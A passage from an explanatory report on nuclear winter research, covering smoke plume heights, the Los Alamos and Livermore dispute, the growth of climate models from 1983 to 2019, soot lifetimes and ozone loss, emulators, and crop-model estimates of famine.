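| Dry, wind 2.5 m/s | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Dry, wind 2.5 m/s, stable air near the ground | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Dry, wind 0.5 m/s | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| 25% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 14.8% | 1.0% |
| 75% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 30.8% | 6.9% |

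Humidity had the largest effect. At 75% humidity, about the global average near the ground, more than three times as much smoke rose above 9 kilometres as in dry air with the same wind. At 25%, the share was slightly lower than in dry air because falling rain dragged some smoke down. A fire with a radius of 4 kilometres produced about four times as much smoke, but in humid air a smaller share of it rose above 9 kilometres.

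No firestorm formed in any of these runs. The fuel in the ignition area burned out within minutes and left only a ring of fire, so the simulated fires probably resemble a forest fire more than a burning city. The smoke in this model also could not absorb sunlight, so the runs did not include self-lofting.

Two atmospheric physicists have since recreated the Los Alamos case with moisture in the air. They used the same air temperatures and estimated the fire's size and heat from the published results. With cells 150 metres wide, the dry plume levelled off at about 5 kilometres. At 70% humidity it rose to 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere began in that simulation, and any humidity above 50% was enough to get it there. The result resembled the dry one only when humidity was 20% or less.

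The Livermore simulations show the same effect. The soot collected at about 15 kilometres when the simulations included the heat from condensing water, and at 8 kilometres when the researchers switched that heat off.

In three sets of simulations with different fires, smoke rose much higher in humid air. This is strong evidence against the smoke heights from Los Alamos, except in very dry weather. It does not establish that 80% of the soot stays in the smoke as it rises, because the Livermore fire model removed no soot by rain before passing it on, and neither did the copy of the Los Alamos case. The National Academies call this removal a major unknown. More computing power would allow a model to simulate clouds and soot together, but the modellers would still need measurements of how soot from a burning city takes up water.

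### Would equal inputs settle the dispute?

When Reisner and colleagues placed 5 Tg of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres, their climate results were similar to those of earlier studies. Hess reports that this soot had an e-folding lifetime of 8.4 years, compared with 4.2 years for the soot from the Reisner group's own fire simulation. The similarity shows that the gap between the two groups' results comes from the amount and height of the soot. It is not an independent check on the climate calculation, because both groups used the same Earth system model.

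Livermore and Los Alamos also agree about the effect of a weak fire. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Livermore's model produced no global effect at the low Los Alamos fuel load, even with condensation included. At Livermore's own, higher fuel load, the soot reduced sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

The result for the weak fire seems to conflict with the humid copy of the Los Alamos case, in which about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre sent soot up to 12 kilometres. A likely explanation is the speed of burning. A kilogram of dry wood releases about 15 million joules, so burning 9 kilograms per square metre in an hour gives

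9 × 15,000,000 J ÷ 3,600 s ≈ 38,000 W/m²

If the same fuel burns over four hours, it releases less than 10,000 watts per square metre. The weakest Livermore fire released 10,000, about a quarter of the figure in the copied case. The groups would therefore have to agree on how fast a city burns as well as how much fuel it holds.

Raising the fuel load alone does not make the Los Alamos results match Livermore's. In the Los Alamos fire with the most fuel, only about 6% of the soot entered the stratosphere during the simulation, roughly the same share as in an earlier run with far less fuel. The simulation still left out condensation, and it ended before the smoke could rise by absorbing sunlight. If both groups used the same fuel and weather and modeled water fully, their plume heights would probably be much closer.

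The groups would still disagree about whether a modern city can burn as a firestorm. The answer depends partly on inputs, such as how much of the fuel ends up under rubble, and partly on physics, such as how much oxygen reaches the flames. Redfern and colleagues found winds of up to 15 metres per second blowing into their fire and concluded that oxygen would not limit it. But their fuel load was 13 kilograms per square metre, so their finding is weak evidence about a fire with 720. In 2019 Reisner reported that recent simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago had not produced a firestorm either. His team was then adding condensation and the chemistry of soot to its model and preparing tests on modern building materials.

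The obvious test is for all the groups to simulate the same city in the same weather for several hours and compare the soot at each height. Any remaining difference would have to come from the physics in their models.

### The last few kilometres

Even in the most favorable conditions that Redfern and colleagues tried, only 7% of the smoke entered the stratosphere directly. Mills and colleagues released all their soot below the base of the South Asian stratosphere, and 60% to 70% of it reached the stratosphere within about two weeks. The large climate effects therefore depend on self-lofting. Robock and colleagues had argued in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that heating by the strong subtropical sun would lift the smoke high into the stratosphere.

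The evidence for this last climb is incomplete. *Review of Ohneiser et al. (2022)*, Fromm's referee report on a study of wildfire smoke, distinguishes smoke that continues to rise within the stratosphere from smoke that rises into it from below. Scientists have clearly observed the first in several cases, but Fromm considered the second a hypothesis that observations had not yet confirmed. Los Alamos and Colorado share an Earth system model in which soot rises in this second way. If real soot rises more slowly, rain has longer to remove it, and both groups' estimates of cooling would fall.

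Newer plume models support the importance of water. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the German research institute KIT, presents a 2025 simulation of the Australian fires of late 2019 and early 2020, which sent smoke as high as 16 kilometres. The model reproduced the complex vertical structure seen in satellite data when it included the heat and moisture from the fires. In other simulations of these fires, thunderclouds form only above a sharp threshold, when the fire gives off more than about 50 kilowatts per square metre. In the humid version of the Los Alamos case, the smoke reached the stratosphere at 40 kilowatts per square metre, so the threshold probably varies with the weather. Near such a threshold, a modest error in the fuel or the speed of burning could decide whether the modelled soot rises 5 kilometres or 12.

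These results also fit much older work. In 1986 Joyce Penner and colleagues at Livermore simulated fires of different strengths, and the smoke from the strongest peaked just below 11 kilometres. Redfern and colleagues found that their own smoke profiles were closer to these than to the 2018 Los Alamos profile. The Los Alamos simulation used far more computing power but left out condensation, and it was probably less accurate than the one from the 1980s.

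### Does the split follow institutional interests?

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) explains the dispute differently. Ross argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons play it down. Severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-destructive even if the enemy never fired back, which would weaken the case for the weapons these laboratories are paid to develop. Ross traces the pattern to the 1980s, when Edward Teller of Livermore called the astronomer Carl Sagan a "propagandizer".

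Part of Ross's evidence is how the weapons scientists behave. He writes that they do not work with the university researchers, who learn of the weapons scientists' studies from conferences and publications. He also cites Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who, when the National Academies committee asked him how soot settles, turned to national security and said that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross takes this as a preference for mild estimates, but a spoken aside is weak evidence of that. He accepts that criticism of the university scientists can be legitimate, and he regards neither side as politically neutral.

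The results do not divide neatly by type of institution. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, yet its 2020 study found that soot from 100 firestorms would reach the stratosphere and cool the Earth. In August 1983, before the best-known nuclear winter paper appeared, the laboratory completed an internal study of cooling after a nuclear war, according to an article on Portside. Scouras and colleagues, whose laboratory does much of its research for the US military, recommend a sustained research programme and renewed attention to nuclear winter in policy.

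Some of the university researchers campaign for the abolition of nuclear weapons. In their slides, Bardeen, Toon and colleagues (2019) name the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophes, as the funder of their programme, and Redfern and colleagues acknowledge the same funder. This campaigning and funding do not make the university results wrong, any more than Department of Energy money makes the Los Alamos results wrong.

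Affiliation can still influence a group's choice of inputs, though not always in the direction of its interests. Hess reports that Reisner and colleagues chose Atlanta partly because a nuclear weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target. This gave them a suburb with little fuel, which made a climate effect less likely, but their assumption that all burned fuel becomes soot made one more likely. The missing condensation was a more serious problem, and other researchers could identify and test it without knowing anyone's motives. Ross's complaint that the groups do not work together is more useful than his account of their interests, because a joint simulation would need the weapons laboratories' computers and both sides' agreement on the inputs.

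## Running the climate model, and what faster computers changed

Once modellers have chosen the amount of soot and its height, a climate model calculates how the soot affects sunlight, temperature and rainfall over the following years. Faster computers have probably improved this step more than any other. In 1983 two Soviet scientists divided the atmosphere into 720 cells, and in 2019 researchers in New Jersey and Colorado used more than 900,000. The newer models raised the estimated duration of the cold from months to more than a decade and added heavy ozone damage to the predicted effects. In these models, 150 Tg of soot would still bring freezing summers to much of the Northern Hemisphere, so the original conclusion has hardly changed.

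### A single column and 720 cells

Turco and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, the American study that gave the subject its name, modelled a single column of air 38 kilometres high with 60 levels. This let them calculate in detail how smoke at each height absorbs sunlight, and run many war scenarios. But a single column has no winds to spread the smoke, so they had to set the smoke's height and rate of removal in advance. The ground in their column represented the middle of a continent, so it stored no heat and cooled as soon as the sunlight dropped. Temperatures in the model fell below freezing for months.

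Real continents receive air from the oceans, which cool slowly. Suppose that smoke takes away 100 watts of sunlight per square metre for 30 days, and that the top 50 metres of the sea share the loss. It takes 4.2 million joules to change the temperature of a cubic metre of water by one degree, so the sea cools by

(100 W/m² × 2,592,000 s) ÷ (50 m × 4,200,000 J/m³ per degree) ≈ 1.2 degrees

Winds carry some of this stored heat over the land. To include it, a model needs an ocean and more than one column.

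Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, made the first three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear winter. Their model's grid cells measured 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, or about 1,300 by 1,700 kilometres at the equator, with two vertical levels covering the atmosphere up to about 12 kilometres. Its upper ocean could cool, while the first American three-dimensional runs kept the sea at a fixed temperature. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran the model once, for 400 simulated days, and land temperatures still fell far below freezing.

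The simulation ran on a BESM-6, a Soviet computer. *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986) cites a description of it as ten times faster than an IBM personal computer, but with less memory. Aleksandrov had used much faster computers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. He spent seven months there in 1978 and used more than 120 hours on its supercomputers, according to Revkin's 1986 magazine profile, *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*. An atmospheric model that he ran in six minutes on NCAR's Cray-1A would have taken 48 hours on a BESM-6, which makes the Cray about 480 times as fast.

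Aleksandrov probably did not study nuclear winter on American supercomputers, although a caption in 1619 Education's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) says he did. According to Revkin, he last used one during a stay at Oregon State University that began in 1980, two years before the paper that started nuclear winter research. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in March 1985. The following year, the Reagan administration sought new limits on Soviet access to American supercomputers because it feared that visiting scientists would use them to break codes or design weapons.

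The Soviet run also contained a serious error. Optical depth measures how strongly a layer dims light. If smoke has an absorption optical depth of τ, the share of overhead sunlight that gets through is

share = e^(−τ)

Turco's group had estimated the total amount of light that the smoke and dust would absorb or scatter, but the Soviet team treated all of it as absorbed. They used an optical depth of 7, which lets through about 0.1% of the light. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague lowered it to 2.2, which lets through 11%, and the cooling became less severe. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at Livermore, had calculated that the original run was equivalent to about 1,000 Tg of smoke. This account comes from Goure's report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, which treats Soviet research on nuclear winter mainly as propaganda. But Stenchikov's own correction supports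 the criticism on this point.

Carl Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for independently confirming the American result. Goure (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, objects that the Soviet scientists had taken the war scenario and the smoke from Western studies, and the atmospheric model from an American one of 1971. The objection is sound. The Soviet run mainly tested whether winds and a cooling ocean would cancel the freeze that Turco's group had found in a single-column model. It was a weak test because the smoke in the model blocked so much sunlight.

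### Twenty to forty days

In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), Covey, Thompson and Schneider used NCAR's atmospheric model, which had much smaller cells and nine levels. They spread smoke with an absorption optical depth of 3 over the northern midlatitudes, enough to block 95% of overhead sunlight, and kept it there for one to three weeks. The interiors of the continents dropped well below freezing within days, whatever the season. This is better evidence than the Soviet run because the smoke was far less dark. However, each simulation covered only 20 days, and the smoke could neither wash out nor rise.

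Robert Malone's team at Los Alamos modelled smoke that moved with the winds and also heated the air. *Atmospheric Perturbations of Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Malone, 1985) describes a model with 20 levels up to 32 kilometres, in which 170 Tg of smoke entered the air below 9 kilometres over the United States, Europe and the western Soviet Union within a week. The model calculated rainfall, so rain could change as the smoke heated the air. As a control, the team released the same mass of an imaginary tracer that wind and rain affected in the same way as smoke, but that absorbed no sunlight.

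The tracer had an e-folding lifetime of five to six days, about the same as real particles in the lower atmosphere. The smoke also washed out quickly at first. But after two weeks the losses in the July run almost stopped, and about a third of the smoke was still in the air on day 40. Sunlight had lifted some of it above the rain. It had also warmed the smoky air to 50 to 80 degrees above normal, which suppressed rain. In effect, the stratosphere now began at about 5 kilometres instead of the usual 10 to 12. In January, when the northern sun is weak, only 5% to 15% of the smoke remained after six weeks.

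The smoke and the tracer differed only in whether they absorbed sunlight, so absorption must be why the smoke lasted longer in the model. The comparison doesn't resolve Fromm's doubt about whether real smoke rises into the stratosphere this way. Malone's runs also showed that adding more smoke protects a larger share of it from rain, because more smoke absorbs more heat, until other effects dominate at about 170 Tg.

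The cooling was milder than in Turco's single-column model. In the first week of the July run, temperatures fell by at least 15 degrees over large parts of the northern continents, and in the sixth week they were still 5 to 15 degrees below normal. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two of the NCAR scientists, published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*, and the milder estimates became known as "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider still expected large consequences, as Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) point out in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*. But some people in policy circles took the term to mean that the theory had been disproved.

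The milder estimates described only the first few weeks. In 1984 Alan Robock had run a much simpler model than the ones at NCAR and Los Alamos. It calculated only the balance of heat in 36 cells, so it needed little enough computing to simulate four years. Although Robock assumed that the smoke would disappear quickly, the cooling lasted for several years because snow and sea ice spread and reflected more sunlight. Three-dimensional models later confirmed this.

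Los Alamos and Robock now describe the 1980s results very differently. In *The Planet Inside a Computer*, a history in the laboratory's magazine, Dickman (2026) writes that in Malone's model the sky would darken but "the world would not freeze". Robock and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that smoke lasts longer than the first studies had assumed. Dickman and Robock's group agree that the matter seemed largely settled by about 1990, but they disagree about how it was settled.

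Malone's publications fit Robock's version better. *Nuclear winter* (Malone and colleagues, 1986), which shares its main title with the 1983 paper, reports a longer-lasting nuclear winter than earlier models had produced, particularly in July. Dickman's phrase may still be literally true of many places in that run, since a drop of 15 degrees would leave a region that is normally at 25 in July at 10. But the simulation ended with a third of the smoke still in the air, so it could not show what the following winter or summer would be like.

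### Ten years of simulated climate

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after 1990. Robock and colleagues took it up again in 2007 using ModelE, a NASA general circulation model with cells of 4 by 5 degrees. It had 23 atmospheric levels reaching up to 80 kilometres and a full ocean with 13 layers. They released 150 Tg of smoke evenly over the United States and Russia during one week in May, at heights of roughly 9 to 13 kilometres, and ran the model for ten years. A second run used 50 Tg. The results for 5 Tg come from their companion study, *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, which averaged three runs of a war between India and Pakistan.

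| Global result in ModelE | 5 Tg | 50 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of sunlight at the surface | 15 W/m² | about 50 W/m² | 100 W/m² |
| Cooling in the first years | 1.25 °C | slightly under half the 150 Tg value | 7–8 °C |
| Loss of rain and snow | 9–10% | about 22% | 45% |
| E-folding lifetime of the soot | 6 years | 5.5 years | 4.6 years |

At the coldest point of the last ice age, the Earth was about 5 degrees colder than it is now. In the 150 Tg run, it quickly cooled by more than that, and after ten years it was still 4 degrees colder than before the war. Summers cooled by more than 20 degrees over large areas of North America and by more than 30 over much of Eurasia. The daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine.

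The 5 Tg case is much milder but still large by historical standards. Pinatubo, the largest volcanic eruption of the 20th century, cut sunlight at the surface by at most 4 watts per square metre, and the effect faded with a lifetime of one year. In the 5 Tg runs, the loss was still 7 watts per square metre after five years. The cooling was almost twice the warming of the previous century, and half a degree of it remained after a decade.

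Three times as much soot causes only about twice as much cooling, because the first part of the soot leaves less sunlight for the rest to absorb. Suppose that 50 Tg blocks 30% of the light. The next 50 Tg then blocks 30% of the remaining 70%, and so on. The total for 150 Tg is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

which is a little more than twice 30%. Uncertainty about the amount of soot therefore matters less for very large wars. Doubling the soot from 5 to 10 Tg would nearly double the loss of light, while doubling it from 150 to 300 Tg would add much less.

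The older models could not have produced these results, even with the same soot. Some of them ended at the top of the troposphere, and Malone's ended at 32 kilometres, so the soot had little room to rise. In ModelE it rose to the upper stratosphere, where it takes years to come down. The full ocean slowed the first cooling and, once it was cold, also slowed the recovery.

### How long the soot remains

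With the 7-year lifetime that Robock and colleagues give for the 5 Tg case in their 2023 review, the amount left after 3 years is

M(3) = 5 Tg × e^(−3/7) ≈ 5 Tg × 0.65 ≈ 3.3 Tg

About 65% of the soot would still be in the air at the third harvest after the war. The 2007 paper gave a soot lifetime of 6 years for the same simulation, and a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues, using a more detailed model that extended higher into the atmosphere, found 8.4 years. The table shows how much the lifetime matters.

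| Particles | E-folding lifetime | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large volcanic eruption | 1 year | 5% | almost none |
| 150 Tg of soot, 2019 model | 3.5 years | 42% | 6% |
| 150 Tg of soot, 2007 model | 4.6 years | 52% | 11% |
| 5 Tg of soot, 2007 model | 6 years | 61% | 19% |
| 5 Tg of soot, 2023 review | 7 years | 65% | 24% |
| 5 Tg of soot, 2014 model | 8.4 years | 70% | 30% |

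In the 5 Tg case, 61% to 70% of the soot is left after 3 years, depending on which published lifetime is used. The choice of lifetime matters more over a decade.

Volcanic particles come down sooner than soot because they absorb little sunlight, so they stay near the base of the stratosphere, and because they are larger than fresh soot, so they fall faster. A small amount of soot also lasts longer than a large amount, because in a very thick cloud the soot on top shades the soot below, which then rises less. The soot in the 5 Tg runs also lasted longer because it was darker and started closer to the equator, where the sun is strong all year.

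Using a single lifetime for the soot is only an approximation. For 150 Tg with a lifetime of 4.6 years, the formula gives 17 Tg after ten years, and ModelE had 19 Tg left at the end of its run. With the lifetime of 3.5 years from the 2019 model, the formula gives about 9 Tg, but less than 2 Tg remained in that model. Its soot particles grew as they aged and fell increasingly fast, so the lifetime shortened during the run.

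### Growing particles and the loss of ozone

In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case with the climate model WACCM4. They simulated 20 years, using grid cells of 1.9 by 2.5 degrees and 66 levels reaching 140 kilometres. The model's ocean component was the Parallel Ocean Program, which Malone's team at Los Alamos had developed after its work on nuclear smoke.

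In ModelE every soot particle had a fixed radius of 0.1 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). In WACCM4 the particles could collide and stick together in loose chains, and the model tracked 21 sizes. Their average radius passed 1 micrometre within two years. Chains of soot fall more slowly than solid balls of the same mass, but these eventually became heavy enough to drop out. This happened even though the cold surface slowed the circulation that normally carries particles out of the stratosphere, with upward air currents more than 80% weaker for up to four years.

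Coupe and colleagues report that the climate in WACCM4 still became colder than in the 2007 ModelE run, by 1 to 2 degrees in years two to five. In year six, both models were 6 degrees below normal. Temperatures in WACCM4 then recovered faster, but they stayed 0.5 to 1 degree below pre-war levels for up to 15 years, well after the soot had gone, because the sea was still cold and sea ice had spread.

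The two models differ more than their similar results suggest. Robock's team gave its 150 Tg the properties of a mixture of soot, dust and other smoke, while Coupe's team used pure soot, which absorbed more than twice as much sunlight per gram. In the 2019 simulation, the darker soot made the climate colder, but the soot was also removed faster, so the climate recovered sooner. With equally dark soot, the two models would probably have differed more in the later years. Each team ran the soot case only once. They argue that natural weather variations are tiny compared with such a large cooling, which is reasonable for global averages but less so for a single region in a single year.

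WACCM4 also calculated ozone chemistry, whereas ModelE had held ozone constant. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The soot heated the part of the stratosphere that contains most of the ozone by more than 100 degrees for about three years, and heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. The soot also warmed the cold layer at the top of the troposphere that normally keeps water vapour out of the stratosphere. More vapour got through, and sunlight split it into fragments that destroyed still more ozone. The extra ultraviolet light would reach the ground only once enough smoke had cleared, after the darkest years.

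The size of the ozone loss was uncertain because the model left out reactions on the surface of the soot and the way soot shades the chemicals below it. According to Mills and colleagues, even the regional war would destroy a great deal of ozone. In *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, Robock lists a later study of the question, led by Charles Bardeen in 2021, that has "extreme ozone loss" in its title.

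More models have also simulated the regional war than any other case. Robock (2016) compares three of them. One has a full ocean and ozone chemistry, another has the chemistry but only a shallow ocean, and ModelE has a full ocean without the chemistry. All three produce marked cooling from 5 Tg, so the cooling does not depend on any one treatment of the ocean or the ozone. The composition of the smoke could matter more. When Francesco Pausata and colleagues mixed the soot with organic carbon in a 2016 simulation, the particles grew faster and left the stratosphere sooner. Their model had only 26 levels and a lower top, which may have limited how high the smoke rose, but Coupe and colleagues accept that organic carbon could shorten the soot's lifetime.

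### What the larger grids cost

The number of cells is the number of rows times the cells in each row times the levels. For the Soviet model of 1983, ModelE and WACCM4 that gives

1983: 15 × 24 × 2 = 720

2007: 46 × 72 × 23 = 76,176

2019: 96 × 144 × 66 = 912,384

The table compares the models. The amounts are for all smoke in the first four rows, a mixture in the fifth and pure soot in the last.

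| Model | Grid (degrees) | Levels | Cells | Simulated time | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | one column | 60 | 60 | 300 days | 225 Tg | Land below freezing for months |
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | 12 × 15 | 2 | 720 | 400 days | 150 Tg, but as dark as about 1,000 Tg | Land far below freezing |
| Covey and colleagues, 1984 | 4.5 × 7.5 | 9 | 17,000 | 20 days | 200 Tg | Continental interiors freeze within days |
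| Malone, 1985 | 4.5 × 7.5 | 20 | 38,000 | 40 days | 170 Tg | Summer cooling of 15 °C or more inland; a third of the smoke remains |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 4 × 5 | 23 | 76,000 | 10 years | 150 Tg | Global cooling of 7–8 °C for years |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | 1.9 × 2.5 | 66 | 912,000 | 20 years | 150 Tg | Global cooling of more than 8 °C; ozone loss |

Smaller cells also need shorter time steps. If the number of steps per day rises in proportion to the fineness of the grid, the 2019 run cost about

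(912,384 ÷ 720) × (7,300 days ÷ 400 days) × (12 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 146,000

times as much as the Soviet one. If the Soviet run took 48 hours, like the model in Revkin's comparison, a BESM-6 would have needed about 16 years for the 2007 simulation and 800 years for the one from 2019. These figures are too low, because the newer models also do more work in each cell. WACCM4 has to calculate ozone chemistry and 21 sizes of soot particle as well as the weather.

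Much of the added computing power went into simulating a taller atmosphere for longer, and horizontal resolution improved only moderately. Between 1984 and 2007, the grid cells shrank only from 4.5 by 7.5 degrees to 4 by 5, while the simulated time rose from 20 days to ten years and the top of the model from 20 kilometres to 80. The taller model and longer runs showed that soot stays up for years, which smaller cells alone would not have shown.

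### Which answers changed

Later models predicted milder cooling in the first weeks. Turco's single-column model had no ocean to supply heat, and the Soviet model simulated far too much darkness, so both overestimated the early cooling over land. For a very large war, the 2019 model also had less soot left after a decade than the 2007 model, because it allowed the particles to grow.

The estimates of how long the cold would last rose the most. In 1983 researchers were asking whether the land would freeze for months, and by 2007 they were asking how many years of harvests would fail. The estimated area affected also grew, because soot high in the stratosphere spreads to the Southern Hemisphere within weeks. Malone had found some of this spread under July conditions but very little under January ones. Even a regional war was now expected to have global effects, although by the reasoning of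 the early models its 5 Tg of smoke would soon have washed out.

The central result for a large war stayed about the same. Toon and colleagues wrote in 2008 that modern climate models confirm the predictions of the 1980s, and *Nuclear Winter Theory* (2019), a historical review, reaches the same conclusion about most of the main findings. This conclusion is fair for the cooling caused by a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere, but not for how much soot would get there.

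In 2007, Robock and colleagues called the total amount of smoke the greatest uncertainty. In 2019, using a much larger model, Coupe and colleagues ranked the number of weapons, their yields and their targets as the greatest uncertainty, and wrote that it "cannot be reduced". They recommend running a range of scenarios instead, which faster computers make easier.

### Kilometre-scale models and emulators

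Thunderstorms are the largest weather systems that lift smoke, but the models of 2007 and 2019 are too coarse to simulate them directly. Robock and colleagues acknowledged that cells of 4 by 5 degrees might not properly simulate how the soot rises. A global model with cells a few kilometres wide can simulate large storms directly, so it could show how much soot they lift and how much their rain removes. It would also dilute the smoke less than a coarse grid does.

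Such a model is still very expensive. With cells 3 kilometres wide, the Earth has about 57 million columns, and 66 levels make 3.7 billion cells, about 4,100 times as many as in WACCM4. The time steps would have to be about 70 times shorter. Together that makes

4,100 × 70 ≈ 290,000

times the work for the same simulated period. The whole advance from the Soviet model to WACCM4 was about half as large. For the computing effort of the 20-year run in 2019, a 3-kilometre model would simulate only about 37 minutes.

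Modellers could sensibly use these models to simulate only the first two weeks, then use the surviving soot as the input to a coarser model of the following ten years. In Malone's July run, rain took roughly two weeks to remove most of the soot it could reach, and by then the surviving soot was high enough to last. This approach would improve the estimate of how much soot survives, provided that modellers have good measurements of how rain removes it.

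Machine learning can also save computing time. An emulator is a program that learns a climate model's behaviour from its past output and estimates new results without solving the equations. Other versions learn from weather records. Training takes a lot of data and computing, but each run after that takes very little. Dickman reports that the US Department of Energy's Earth system model already uses AI for fast global and regional predictions. An emulator of a nuclear winter model could cover thousands of wars that nobody has simulated, with different soot amounts, heights, seasons and locations, which would suit the range of scenarios that Coupe and colleagues recommend.

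The weakness of an emulator is that it has no physical laws to fall back on when conditions leave the range of its training data. Weather records contain no stratosphere 100 degrees warmer than normal and no summer with 35% of the usual sunlight, so an emulator trained on them alone should not be trusted with a nuclear winter. Even training on simulated wars is not enough if they are all small. Suppose an emulator learned from the 5 Tg runs that each teragram cools the Earth by a quarter of a degree. For 150 Tg it would predict

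150 × 0.25 = 37.5 degrees

With soot about as dark, WACCM4 gives less than 10 degrees of cooling. Straight-line extrapolation from the small cases fails because soot in a thick cloud shades other soot, and the small cases show almost no sign of this effect.

A real emulator can learn curves as well as straight lines, but it needs training runs that show where the response bends. Robock lists a 2026 paper by Cheryl Harrison and colleagues that makes the output of their nuclear war simulations easier to use, and this output could supply some of those runs. Modellers could train an emulator on the smallest and largest wars, leave out the 50 Tg run, and check whether the emulator predicts it. If it passes several such tests, it is reasonable to use it for amounts of soot between those it was trained on. For a war outside that range, or for smoke with a different composition, someone would first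 have to run the full climate model.

An emulator also reproduces the errors of the model it was trained on. One trained on ModelE would predict about 19 Tg of soot still in the air after ten years, however many times it was run, because the particles in ModelE never grow. Conventional climate models have a related problem, because modellers adjust the models' rules for clouds and rain to fit today's climate. But these models also use the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, which still holds in a nuclear winter, so they have a much better basis than an emulator for calculating a climate that nobody has observed.

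## Turning cooling into crop losses and deaths

A climate model calculates how cold, dark and dry the years after a nuclear war would be. To estimate how many people would die, researchers feed its results into a crop model, which calculates the harvests, and then make assumptions about who gets the remaining food. The best-known death tolls come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. In the smallest war they studied, the assumptions about trade, animal feed and food sharing affect the death toll more than the cooling does.

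### How a crop model works

A crop model simulates how much a plant grows each day, given that day's sunlight, temperature and rain, and repeats this until harvest to get a yield. Less light reduces photosynthesis, dry soil slows growth, and frost can damage or kill the plant.

Cold also delays ripening. Modellers describe this with growing degree days, which add up how far each day's average temperature is above the minimum at which the crop develops:

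degree days = sum of (daily temperature − base temperature)

Days below the base temperature count as zero. A typical base is 8 degrees for maize, 10 for rice and 0 for winter wheat. Suppose a maize variety needs 1,500 degree days to ripen. At an average of 20 degrees, it accumulates 12 a day and ripens in 125 days. In a summer 5 degrees colder, it accumulates 7 a day and needs 214 days, by which time autumn frost may well have killed it. In Xia's simulation of a 150 Tg war, the world's cropland cools by up to 14.8 degrees on average. Cooling of that size would turn a 20-degree summer into one of about 5 degrees, which is below maize's base temperature, so the maize would never develop.

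### Six crop models and a small war

Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, ran six crop models on the standard 5 Tg war. They took the temperature, rain and sunlight from two sets of climate simulations with three runs each, and combined each of the 15 years after the war with the recorded weather of 31 past years. For each crop, that makes

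2 × 3 × 15 × 6 × 31 = 16,740

simulated years of global harvests. Over the first five years, production falls by 13% for maize, 17% for soybeans, 11% for wheat and 3% for rice. The combined loss in a single year reaches 12%, about four times the largest drop on record. Most of the damage is north of 30 degrees latitude, in countries such as the United States and China, while slight cooling helps some crops in the tropics.

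To find the cause of the losses, Jägermeyr and colleagues also changed one part of the climate at a time. For maize, the cold alone cut global production by 5%, weaker sunlight by 3.7%, less rain by 2.5% and reduced heat radiation from the sky by 0.9%. These add up to 12.1%, the same as the loss when everything changed together.

The models differ more on the causes of the losses than on the total. In one model, LPJmL, weaker sunlight raised the maize harvest by 3% because plants lost less water. In another, GEPIC, it cut the harvest by 7.8%. The effect of the cold ranged from 1.8% to 9.6%, mainly because the models differ on how much warm countries would gain. Jägermeyr and colleagues consider the similar totals a reason for confidence. That is reasonable for a small war, but models that differ on the effect of dim light could give very different results for a war that blocked much more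 sunlight.

The models are also less well tested for cold than for heat. They reproduce crop losses from real heatwaves, but Jägermeyr and colleagues knew of no similar global check for cold. Nobody has calibrated the models for the light conditions of a nuclear winter, according to Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a 2026 submission to a United Nations panel by the researcher Jehn. Trials in growth chambers are under way.

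Stored food delays the shortage. The world's wheat stocks equal about a quarter of a year's use before the war, and in the simulation they drop to 6% in the second year and below 1% in the third. Wheat consumption therefore barely changes in the first year, but is 14% lower by the fourth. By year five, 71 countries with 1.3 billion people have lost more than a fifth of their maize and wheat. Jägermeyr and colleagues assumed that trade continues, and they did not estimate deaths. They also left India and Pakistan out of the main totals. If farming in both countries failed completely, the global loss would double to 22% for wheat and rise from 3% to 22% for rice.

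### How Xia and colleagues count the dead

Xia's team simulated six amounts of soot with one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. The crop model covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the team applied their average loss to all other crops. Calories from crops fall by 7% in the first five years after the 5 Tg war, a smaller loss than the six-model average, and by up to 50% after the 47 Tg war. After the 150 Tg war they fall by about 90% in years three and four. Food from the sea declines less because the sea cools more slowly, but wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

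The team then worked out how much food each country would have per person in the second year, assuming that people had eaten all stored food in the first. It also assumed that international trade in food stops. For each type of food, this means

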